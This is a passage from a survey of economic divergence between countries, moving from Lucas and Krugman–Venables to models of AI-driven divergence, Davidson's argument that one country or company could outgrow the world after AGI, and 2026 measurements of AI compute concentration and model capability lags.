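Inequality between countries rises at first because a few are growing and most are not. It falls once most of the world's people live in countries that have started growing, even though the last countries to start are further behind the leader than any country was before. In the end all countries have the same income per person, so the first country to grow has lost its lead and each country's share of world output matches its share of world population.

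In Lucas's model, the gap closes completely because late starters automatically grow at the leader's rate, plus the bonus. In Nelson and Phelps's model, followers grow only by copying, so they must stay some distance behind to have anything to copy. Lucas's result also depends on every country eventually starting to grow and never stopping. Before the gap closes, it can become very large if the leader grows fast. A country that waits 50 years to start falls behind by a factor of 2.7 if the leader grows at 2 percent a year, and by a factor of nearly 150 at 10 percent.

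The model fits the first half of the record well. Lucas (2004), in *The Industrial Revolution*, estimates that incomes in the English-speaking countries exceeded those in the poor countries of Africa and Asia by a factor of about two in 1850 and six in 1900. He finds that incomes in Africa and in Asia outside Japan stayed at around 600 dollars per person until 1950. After that, Japan and continental Europe caught up with the leaders, and South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, which had been among the poorest economies, reached at least a third of the American income level.

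The second half fits less well. In 2000 Lucas expected inequality between countries to largely disappear during the twenty-first century, but in a later essay he found about as much of it in 1990 as in 1960. Western Europe's lead over East Asia has risen and fallen much as in the model, but its lead over sub-Saharan Africa has not come back down. Lucas argued that countries held back by "socialist planning or simply by corruption and lawlessness" would join one after another. They may, but the model gives no reason to expect it, because in it chance determines when each country starts. Nor does the model explain why India had mechanized cotton mills for almost a century before its income per person began to rise.

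### When industry gathers in one country

A country may lose its industry even if its producers know every technique. In *Globalization and the Inequality of Nations*, Krugman and Venables (1995) model two regions, North and South, with the same tastes, technology and number of workers. Both can farm and manufacture. Factories have economies of scale and buy many of their parts and machines from other factories.

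When transport is very expensive, each region makes its own manufactures and wages are equal. As transport gets cheaper, firms can serve both regions from one place. Suppose North happens to have slightly more factories. Firms that make parts find more customers there, and firms that buy parts get them more cheaply. So more firms move north, which makes it even more attractive. Beyond a critical point, North becomes the industrial core and South is left mainly with farming. If people spend more than half their income on manufactures, wages in North rise above the farming wage. Real wages fall in South because its people now have to import most of their manufactures.

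Krugman and Venables measure transport costs by t, the number of units a firm must ship for one to arrive. The even split between the regions breaks down when t falls below

t* = [(1 + μ)(σ(1 + μ) − 1) / ((1 − μ)(σ(1 − μ) − 1))]^(1/(σ − 1))

Here μ is the share of a factory's costs that goes on other manufactures, and σ measures how readily customers switch between competing products. With σ at 5 and μ at 0.5, the critical value is 1.9, so industry gathers in one region once transport losses fall to a little less than half of each shipment. With μ at 0.3, transport costs have to fall to 1.42, and with μ at 0.7 only to 3.04. If factories buy nothing from one another, the critical value is 1 and the regions stay equal at any positive transport cost, so trade among factories drives the split.

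In this model, an early lead can last at transport costs too high to create one. When these costs are slightly above the critical value, two equal regions stay equal, but a region that already has most of the industry keeps it. As transport costs continue to fall, however, being close to suppliers matters less, and South's lower wages begin to attract factories. When transport costs almost nothing, wages are equal again. Industry returns only because workers cannot migrate. If they could follow the factories north, South would have no wage advantage to draw the factories back. North can slow the return with a tariff, which keeps its own wages higher by holding back industry in South.

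This sequence resembles the loss of India's textile industry in the nineteenth century, when steamships and railways made transport cheaper, and the later spread of factories through East Asia. Krugman and Venables didn't take the resemblance too seriously. Their working title was "History of the World, Part I", and they thought other causes, such as changes in production technology, had very likely mattered more. They also noted that their model contains no capital, although much of the political argument about globalization is about investment moving abroad.

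### When investment flows to the leader

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Widen the Gap Between Rich and Poor Nations* (Alonso, Kothari and Rehman, 2020) describes a model in which investment is central. The model has one rich country and one developing country. Firms in both use workers, ordinary capital and "robots", which include AI and other new technologies. Robots can do the work of people, and advances in AI make the robots more productive.

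The rich country starts with higher productivity, so its wages are higher and its firms gain more by replacing workers. It therefore uses more robots from the beginning and benefits more when they improve. Alonso and colleagues also found that higher wages go with much heavier use of robots in real economies.

Better robots also raise the return on investment, especially in the rich country, so savings move there from the developing one. Suppose the developing country normally invests 30 units a year at home, and factories and machines worth 25 units wear out. If 10 of the 30 units go abroad instead, the remaining 20 don't replace what wears out, and the country's stock of capital shrinks. Its output falls for a time, even though nobody there has become worse at producing anything. Savers who invested abroad still collect the returns, so the country's income falls by less than its output.

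The fall can become permanent if robots replace unskilled workers but make skilled ones more productive. Developing countries tend to specialize in goods that need a lot of unskilled labour. Robots push down the price of those goods, so a developing country has to export more to pay for the same imports. Investing there becomes less attractive, and the country's output may end up lower than before, not just lower relative to the rich country's.

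Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends on how easily robots replace people. If robots mostly made workers more productive, a country's low wages would give investors less reason to put their money elsewhere. The model also takes the rich country's initial productivity advantage as given. A developing country that raised its productivity would attract more robots and ordinary capital, so copying, which closes the gap in Lucas's model, would also work against divergence in this one.

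In more recent models, the timing of adoption is central. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) finds that advanced economies adopt AI earlier and immediately grow faster, while later adopters first face a higher cost of capital. The divergence in the model is temporary but could last a long time, and reforms that raise productivity and skills lead to earlier adoption.

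In *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026), barriers to investment hurt lagging economies, which need foreign capital and technology to catch up. Political tension between countries makes both harder to get. In Alonso and colleagues' model, open capital markets draw capital out of the developing country, but here they help lagging economies catch up. The two results are compatible because capital goes where it earns most. A country ready to use AI can borrow abroad to build data centres and factories, while the savings of a country that isn't ready may fund them elsewhere.

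## The argument that one country could outgrow the world after AGI

Since the industrial revolution, no country has produced half of the world's output, but Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and economic growth, argues that one might after AGI. In an essay that Forethought published in August 2025, he tentatively concludes that the country that leads in AI could probably outgrow the world, meaning that it would reach a dominant share of world output by growing faster than everyone else, without conquest. He thinks this would require a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology.

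### Why AI might cause explosive growth

Growth is usually called explosive if world output rises by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30 percent, output doubles every 2.6 years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, traces the possibility of such growth to the feedback loop in Kremer's model, in which more people produce more ideas and more ideas support a larger population. The loop broke when richer people began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because an economy can spend its output on more AI workers.

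Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the loop into a simple model in which machines do all the work:

Y = A·Kᵝ

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is the stock of machines, including AI workers, and β measures how strongly output responds to more machines. If β is 1, twice as many machines produce twice as much. Spending on research raises A, although each improvement is harder to find than the last. Growth accelerates if

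β + r > 1

where r is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 percent. An estimate for the United States puts r at about 0.32, so β has to be above 0.68. In today's economy, machines and buildings earn about a third of income, which suggests a β of about 0.33 and a sum of only 0.65. More machines help less when there are no extra people to run them. AI that could replace those people would push β towards 1.

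Explosive growth might not require better technology. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computing hardware for an AI worker as capable as a person would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by 30 percent a year just by adding AI workers and equipment. The estimate leaves out the robots needed for physical work.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) link AI research to the rest of the economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They find that growth becomes explosive if two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In one loop, advances in one field of research help other fields. In the other, higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors makes growth explosive within six years.

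### Reasons to doubt it

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to the prediction of explosive growth. They rated five as unlikely to prevent it: regulation, shortages of inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, unreliable AI, and statistics that miss the growth. They rated the other four as very unlikely to prevent it: harder research than expected, customers who prefer human workers, the failure of computers and electricity to speed up growth, and the limits of physics. If each had a 10 percent chance of preventing explosive growth and they were independent, there would be a 61 percent chance that at least one would prevent it. They think the risks overlap, which lowers the total, and conclude that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

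Slow automation is probably the most serious of these objections. If AI multiplied output 10,000-fold at an even pace over 80 years, growth would be only about 12 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the last tasks to be automated hold back all the others, and that much of the growth would therefore come quickly near the end.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticises the models themselves. Whether growth accelerates in these models depends on whether returns fall just above or just below a critical value. The estimate of 0.32 describes human researchers in an ordinary economy, and there is no good reason to expect it to hold for billions of AI researchers. The essay also argues that somebody has to want the output. A pizzeria can keep getting more efficient, but its customers eventually have enough pizza. The essay forecasts a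 fast but temporary acceleration, with growth unlikely to stay at 30 percent a year.

The point about the estimate is good, but the point about demand matters less for the balance of power, because a government or company could use its output to build more factories instead of consumer goods. Erdil and Besiroglu note that energy use, chip production and military strength could grow explosively even if consumer demand held back GDP.

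Most forecasts are far lower. In a survey that Davidson reviewed in 2021, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100, though they were not asked to consider advanced AI. A RAND model of 2025 to 2045 suggests AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to growth. The most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* has GDP 32 percent higher by 2030, whereas growth of 30 percent a year would nearly triple an economy in four years.

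If all countries grow at the same rate, however fast, each keeps the same share of world output. Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the world therefore needs larger economies to grow faster than smaller ones, at least for a while. That may not happen if land is in fixed supply, as in Trammell and Korinek's model.

### Why the leader needs half of world output

Davidson begins with the superexponential model, in which countries neither trade nor learn from one another and the largest pulls away. In Forethought's example, the leader's economy is 50 percent larger than a rival's, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of about 3 percent. If both economies later double every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large.

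Trade changes the result because when countries trade and share ideas, the size of the whole trading bloc determines how fast they grow. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output at market exchange rates, so the countries that produce the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country, or a bloc that acts as one, must produce more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

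A country with a bare majority of world output would take a very long time to reach an overwhelming share. In Davidson's equation, a country that starts with 60 percent has to grow almost 200-fold to reach 99 percent, while the rest of the world grows threefold. A bloc that starts with 51 percent has to grow about 2,400-fold, and after growing a hundredfold it would have only 84 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth could support about 100 times as much built-up land and 1,000 times as much energy use. Without more efficient technology, a bloc with a small majority would reach those limits before it reached 99 percent.

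### Whether Britain's rise is a good precedent

To argue that the United States could reach half of world output, Davidson points out that Britain's share rose eightfold. He says a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. According to a footnote in the Forethought essay, he multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight. Multiplying the 25 percent share itself would give an impossible 200 percent. The ratio rises from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives the United States 73 percent of the total. By the same method, China would go from 20 percent to 67 percent.

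Davidson's method is sound, because when a country's share of world output is small, that share and the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's rise by almost the same factor. In his figures, Britain's share rose eightfold, from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900, while the ratio rose 8.6-fold. But 1500 is too early a starting date, because much of the increase came before Britain had factories.

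The table applies the rise in Britain's ratio up to 1870 to the United States. The last column starts from an American share of about 15 percent at purchasing power parity, the measure Maddison used for Britain's output.

| Start of Britain's rise | Rise in Britain's ratio to the rest by 1870 | American share, starting from 25 percent | American share, starting from 15 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
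| 1500 | 8.9 times | 75 percent | 61 percent |
| 1700 | 3.3 times | 52 percent | 37 percent |
| 1820 | 1.8 times | 38 percent | 24 percent |

If Britain's rise is measured from 1700, a similar rise would take the United States just past half of world output, and only at market exchange rates, which is weak support for a prediction of 70 percent. Almost half of Britain's rise also came from population growth. Davidson could answer that AI workers would take the place of extra people and multiply much faster than Britons did. That may be true, but the argument would then depend on what AI can do, and Britain's history would add little support.

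The American economy grew about twentyfold relative to the rest of the world between 1820 and 1950, so very large gains are possible. But the United States began with less than 2 percent of world output and had a continent to expand across. A country that already has a quarter of world output would have to take share from much larger rivals, most of which would be trying to copy it.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

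No country makes everything a modern economy needs. The most advanced chips, for example, require machines from ASML, a Dutch company with no real competitor. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would do great economic damage. He imagines a United States that already produces more than half of world output and cuts itself off, and output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level. In this scenario, the American share is unchanged, and the country can still outgrow the others.

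The loss would be brief if growth were fast enough. An economy that doubles every year recovers from a threefold fall in about 19 months, and one that doubles every week recovers in 11 days. Davidson thinks a country might accept that loss for lasting dominance. It could also reduce its dependence gradually, or use the threat of leaving to win a trade deal that protects its lead.

His example assumes that the break hurts everyone equally. Suppose the leader produces 60 units and the rest of the world produces 40. If the break cuts the leader's output by two-thirds and everyone else's by half, both end up with 20, and the leader no longer produces most of the world's output. Whoever controls the parts that are hardest to replace has a strong bargaining position, even with a smaller economy.

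### Selling technology abroad

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by reproducing training methods that American companies had developed. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it showed a graph of the model doing better when it used more computing power to work out an answer, and that graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who pay to use a model can train their own on its answers, and foreign engineers can take apart any robot or chip they can buy.

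Davidson expects American companies to spread the technology themselves. AI supplies mental work, which is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and physical labour, and most of those are outside the United States. In the Forethought essay's example, German workers use instructions from American AI to make robots with the machines they already have. The first robots are therefore made in Germany, where they help build the next generation. If several AI companies compete for the business, the German firms may keep most of the profit.

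To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make both sides richer. Each sale benefits the American seller but also teaches foreigners something, and no single company has a reason to weigh that against its profit. A ban would make the United States poorer in the short run and might send customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson thinks a government would be most likely to attempt a ban after a coup by a small group that wanted to dominate the world, or as part of an alliance against authoritarian countries, which could build on today's controls on AI chips.

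Britain tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning the emigration of mechanics and the export of machines, but it failed. Erdil and Besiroglu cite this failure as evidence that governments will struggle to hold back AI. It also counts against the idea that a leading country could keep AI to itself.

### Secrets without human employees

In the 2025 discussion of Davidson's essay, Kokotajlo repeated his view that leaks would speed up less than research, so the British precedent would not apply. If AI made progress 100 times faster in one country, foreign engineers would still need months or years to take a new product apart and work out how to make it, and it would be obsolete before they finished. Leaks would also stop once AI systems had replaced the human staff, because nobody would be left to bribe, recruit or hire away, and a spy could not get a job in a data centre full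 of AI researchers.

Davidson agreed that spying would become much harder but thought only a small part of technology spreads that way. Companies reveal far more by selling and publishing. He also saw no reason why copying should speed up less than invention if both sides used AI, since a copier has the finished product as a clue. The leading country's companies would also still earn more by working with foreign factories and workers than by avoiding them.

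Kokotajlo replied that the two sides would not have comparable AI. The leader might be the only one with superhuman systems for months, and six months at 100 times the normal speed equals 50 years of ordinary progress. He accepted that new factories would be built abroad, but pointed out that Europeans had built many mines, plantations and railways in their colonies without giving up control. Davidson found that comparison "chilling", though he noted that foreign governments could tax what the factories produced.

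Both men can find support in the history of cotton. Samuel Slater brought Arkwright's methods to Rhode Island from memory, which would be impossible if no human knew the methods. The Cockerills sold machines to anyone who could pay, and follower countries could still buy technology this way for as long as selling it was profitable. Whether copying can speed up as much as discovery depends on how good the followers' AI is while the leader is ahead.

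Davidson conceded that a country using AI six months behind the frontier might be unable to copy fast enough during a very rapid burst of progress. But he expected the burst to end when software improvements ran out, after which other countries would soon have equally good AI. If building industry then took many more years, they would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo thought the leader's industry would grow too quickly for that, and that the leader would probably sabotage its rivals in the meantime.

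Davidson also asked why a country, rather than a company, would pull ahead. An American company that kept its best AI to itself would leave other American firms behind along with foreign ones. If it sold access to other American firms, it would have the same reason to sell to Dutch and Taiwanese ones. A country would pull ahead as a whole only if its government forced companies to favour domestic customers. This seems right, and it means that whether one country could outgrow the world depends more on politics than the growth equations imply.

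### Alliances that might split

An alliance could pass half of world GDP more easily than one country could. The Forethought essay adds up the shares of the United States (25 percent), the European Union (15), Japan (4), Britain (3), Canada (2) and Australia (1.5) to get 50.5 percent, so the group would lose its majority if any one member left. These shares are measured at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, the same group is well below half.

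An alliance that outgrew everyone else would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 join forces and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join.

Davidson gives several reasons why countries might join an alliance anyway. Some may accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. The members might share an ideology that no smaller faction could use to exclude the others, or AI might help them make binding promises. The problem is smaller for a single country because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. The objection is therefore weak against one country and stronger against an alliance, but only an alliance produces close to half of world output today.

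### Unclaimed resources in space

A country might also pull ahead by taking resources that nobody owns. Trammell and Korinek note that people use less than a five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's output. Davidson argues that a country able to collect most of the rest of that output would have an economy far larger than any on Earth.

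Whether this would increase the leader's share depends on how countries divide the resources. If a country with 60 percent of world output got 60 percent of the sunlight, its share would not change. It would rise only if the first to arrive could take nearly everything, for example if its self-copying machines filled the available space before anyone else's arrived. Davidson leaves open whether this could happen. Rivals who saw it coming would have strong reasons to interfere. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also bars states from claiming territory in space, although a treaty might not restrain a country that was far ahead.

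A country could still make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Other countries would normally catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. But if a leader with 90 percent of world output took 90 percent of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, the others would produce less even after matching its technology. The Forethought essay presents this as the more secure half of the argument, since it requires only that countries claim resources in proportion to the size of their economies.

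The first farmers and the United States also gained much of their share by filling land. Followers could not copy this the way they could copy a technique. The leading country after AGI could similarly expand into the rest of the solar system, which, unlike that land, has no people living on it. The argument is weakest on timing, because the country would need large-scale industry in space before it lost its lead on Earth.

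Even an enormous economy might not give a country control over the rest of the world. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson conceded that he should have addressed this. Others in the discussion thought that a large enough technological lead would eventually let the leading country disable those weapons. If so, the decisive strategic advantage would come from military technology, and the large economy would only have helped pay for it.

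### Whether one company could do it

Davidson thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but he calls the possibility "surprisingly plausible". A company can coordinate its own staff and refuse sales that would help competitors. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by being the first to automate its own research and then buying most of the world's computing power.

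How large a lead one country could gain depends on how sharply automated research speeds up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) models a loop in which better software does more research, which improves the software further. Progress accelerates if the gains from extra research outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. With the paper's values, software has to double in quality about 8.5 times before progress is ten times as fast as at the start. Each doubling takes about three quarters as long as the one before, so nine of them take less than four times as long as the first. If the first took three months, progress would be ten times as fast within a year. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* cautions that adding researchers does not speed up work in proportion when some steps have to wait for others.

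A monopoly on mental work would not be enough, because most production also needs factories and machines. Davidson estimates that the world's productive capital is worth about 400 trillion dollars, or four times annual output. He supposes that the company acquires 1 trillion dollars' worth and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. If its machines can build copies of themselves every month, then

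$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

and the company owns more capital than everyone else combined. The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Capital after nine months | Time to reach 400 trillion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2.2 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |
| 2 years | $1.3 trillion | 17 years |

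These figures favour the company because they assume that no one else's capital grows. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that AGI could fully automate physical production even without new technology. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates from American data that a fully automated economy using today's technology could double in about a year at most, or about two years if its owners consumed a moderate part of the output. Davidson also estimated a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AGI. At that speed, the company would have less than half a percent of the world's capital when its monopoly ended.

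Davidson later decided that his estimate had started from too early a point. The company would have much better AI by the end of the burst of software progress, so its machines might double faster than he had first estimated. He thought the most plausible version had a six-month lead, 250 billion dollars of capital, and machines that doubled in a month at first and then faster, though he said he would still bet against it. To reach 400 trillion dollars in six months, that capital would have to double more than ten times, or once every 17 days on average.

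The target may be too high, since much of the world's existing capital would be of little use to an economy run by robots. If only a tenth of it were useful, the company would have to reach 40 trillion dollars, which takes between five and six doublings from 1 trillion. Even then, it would need to double its capital about every seven weeks for nine months without governments intervening. It would also need help from firms such as ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait for a rival with AI nearly as good. Kokotajlo expected the company to get around these firms by buying them, hacking them or hiring away their suppliers, but Davidson thought that replacing their machinery and know-how would take many months, which would leave the company too little time to reach the target.

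### Catch-up growth after AI

Poor countries could fall further behind even if no single country or company dominated the world. Rafael Latham-Proença's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) examines what happens if poor countries adopt AI in production later than rich ones. It assumes they lag by a fixed number of years, so the income gap widens as growth in the rich countries speeds up.

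He expects the delay partly because automation pays best where wages are high. In his example, a robot costs 50,000 dollars a year and replaces one worker. It saves an employer in Seattle 15,000 dollars, but in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker earns 2,000 dollars, it loses 48,000. Allen made much the same argument about the spinning jenny. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note on the model, shows how a steady fall in the cost of automation produces a fixed delay:

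delay = (years for machine costs to halve) × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in a poor country than in a rich one, and the cost of machines halves every three years, machines will become competitive in the poor country about ten years later than in the rich one.

In the main scenario, rich economies take 15 years to automate fully and then grow by 18 percent a year, while poor countries follow ten years behind. After 25 years, average income in the poor countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. The gap could then stay the same, close because leading countries slow down or poor countries speed up, or widen without limit if growth keeps accelerating. Latham-Proença does not think we should count on poor countries catching up quickly, because the gains in his model come from expensive machines as well as ideas.

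The scenario covers 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, whose average income is 4,200 dollars. They produce about 23 trillion dollars a year, a fifth of world output. If their share would have stayed the same without the delay, cutting their output to a fifth of what it would have been would lower that share to about 5 percent. A group that includes the United States, China, Europe and Japan would produce the other 95 percent, so output would be far more concentrated even if no member of the group outgrew the rest.

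A fixed delay may be too short for some countries and too long for others. Latham-Proença concedes that poor infrastructure, conflict or weak institutions could stop a country from ever automating as fully as the leaders, as happened with many industrial techniques. But Nelson and Phelps expected followers to adopt faster when there was more to gain. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, argue that catching up will depend less on access to AI than on the ability to use it productively. If they are right, a leading country could pull away from much of the world even if it kept none of its AI secret.

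## Measurements of AI: how concentrated it is and how fast it spreads

Measurements of the AI systems of late 2026 show how much of the technology one country holds and how long followers take to match the leaders. They cannot show how AGI would change the balance of economic power, because these systems cannot do all the mental work that people do.

### The White House on a second Great Divergence

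In January 2026 the White House compared AI with the industrial revolution. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI will cause a second divergence between countries. It answers mainly by ranking countries, with the United States first, China second and the European Union third on most measures of investment, model performance and use. It also argues that AI could greatly raise GDP in countries that embrace it.

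It gives no estimate of how far other countries would fall behind. In the forecasts it collects, AI raises GDP by between 1 and 45 percent, mostly over about ten years. One of these forecasts comes from the Alonso model, in which the American gain is largest if AI mainly replaces unskilled workers. Even a 45 percent gain over ten years would add less than four percentage points a year to growth.

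The Council cites Hanson's estimate that the economy would grow by 45 percent a year if machines could do every human task, but calls the implications of AGI "generally outside the scope" of its analysis. Its paper therefore doesn't support or contradict Davidson's claim that one country could outgrow the world.

Its authors also serve a government that wants "American AI dominance", and they end by praising its policies. Most of their figures come from outside researchers, but they emphasize those that make the United States look strong. For example, they put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, a ratio of twelve to one. They also cite an estimate that the Chinese state would spend $56 billion on AI in 2025. Adding that to China's private figure cuts the ratio to less than two to one. The comparison is rough because the years differ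 and it leaves out American public spending, but it shows how much the ratio depends on which spending is counted.

### Who holds the computing power

AI companies need huge numbers of specialised chips to train and run their models. The Council's figure for the American share of the world's AI computing capacity, 74 percent, comes from the research group Epoch AI. In May 2025 Epoch AI found that clusters in the United States provided about three quarters of the computing performance of large chip clusters, and clusters in China provided 15 percent. The Council notes that Epoch AI's dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, so it could easily miss clusters that their owners don't disclose.

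Epoch has since tried another method, using customs records to track chips as they leave Taiwan, where nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged. It estimated in October 2026 that the United States had acquired 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78 percent of what was added in the first half of 2026. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives these figures and puts China's share at about 10 percent. The two methods have different weaknesses but give very similar estimates of the American share, which makes it fairly credible.

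A Chinese estimate of the American lead is much smaller. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told a conference in September 2026 that the United States had 46 percent of global computing capacity and China 21 percent (Li 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). But Wu was describing computing capacity in general, and the American lead is greatest in advanced AI chips.

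America's share of AI chips, about three quarters, is far above the 23 percent of world manufacturing that Britain reached at its peak, but a fairer comparison is with cotton spinning, the fast-growing sector of the early industrial revolution. Around 1810 Britain had roughly three quarters of the mechanical spindles in Britain, the French Empire and the United States combined. A century later it had 40 percent of the world's. Britain's early share of the new sector was therefore about as large as America's share of AI chips is now, and it shrank over several generations.

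Shares of computing power can change much faster than that. Epoch's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales grow steadily at that rate, chips sold in the past twelve months provide about three fifths of the total computing power ever sold, so a country could gain or lose a dominant share within a few years. So far, the American share of new purchases has been rising.

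The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the largest American companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2 percent of American GDP. By comparison, the Council estimates that investment in American railways peaked at 2.6 percent of GDP in 1854.

Ownership is also concentrated among companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had roughly 25 percent, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The companies that build the best models do not necessarily own the most chips. OpenAI's data centres had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, which on these figures is between 8 and 9 percent of the world total. In Davidson's scenario for a single dominant company, that company buys up most of the world's computing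 power, and no company is close to owning that much yet.

### How far followers trail the leaders

To compare models, Epoch combines their scores on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American. The table gives the average time by which followers have trailed. Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model runs only on computers its developer controls. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

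| Comparison | Period | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones | 2023 to early 2026 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, cybersecurity only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best model in the world was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. An open-weight model counted as level with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples. If its actual score had to be higher than the older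 leader's, the lag would be six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, and the leading score rises by about 14 points a year, so the gap equals about seven months of progress.

Even that may be too short, because developers can train their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and put open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. In May 2026 the US government's testing centre found Chinese models about eight months behind. A commenter in *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* offered a less charitable reading, that American models do best on tests that only the American government can run.

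Developers' own results are not neutral either. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, then by far the largest open-weight model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Most of these estimates of the lag fall between four and ten months, and the private tests suggest the upper half of that range.

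American companies are much closer to one another. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. By November 17, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it at the top of Epoch's index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Developing such a model takes much longer than eight days, so OpenAI did not copy Anthropic's model in that time, and the two companies had evidently been working at about the same level for some time.

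Which model is ahead depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but finds it weak at software engineering. For the previous pair of models, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found OpenAI's model two points ahead overall (less than two months of progress) but three points behind in software.

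### Who uses AI

AI use is spread more widely across countries than chip ownership, because people in poorer countries can often use a new model as soon as it comes out. The Council cites an estimate that middle-income countries accounted for half of all use of generative AI in 2024. The United States accounts for only 19 percent of visits to ChatGPT. The Council also reports that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of at least nine each year.

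Middle-income countries accounted for half of all AI use, but they have about three quarters of the world's people, so their use per person was low. On these figures, people in rich countries used AI roughly four times as much as people in middle-income countries. Low-income countries, with a little under a tenth of the world's people, accounted for less than 1 percent of use. The Council attributes this partly to shortages of electricity, internet access and digital skills.

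Comin and Mestieri found a similar pattern in earlier technologies. Over time, new technologies reached poor countries sooner, but the gap in how much people used them widened. With AI, the delay has almost disappeared for anyone with a good internet connection, so nearly all the difference is in how much people use it. Website visits probably understate that difference, because a student asking for help with an essay and a company with thousands of AI agents writing its software both count as users.

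Foreign users also depend on computers they don't control. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered it, by Anthropic's account, to bar every foreign national from the model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* (Louie) describes how Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the model off for everyone. Anthropic has since released newer versions for general use. Parliament had no such power over a steam-powered mill once it was running in a foreign country. An open-weight model is more like the mill, because its developer cannot take back the copies that people have downloaded.

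### Distillation and chip controls

Developers can train their own models on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from building competing models this way, but the technique is common and not in itself illegal.

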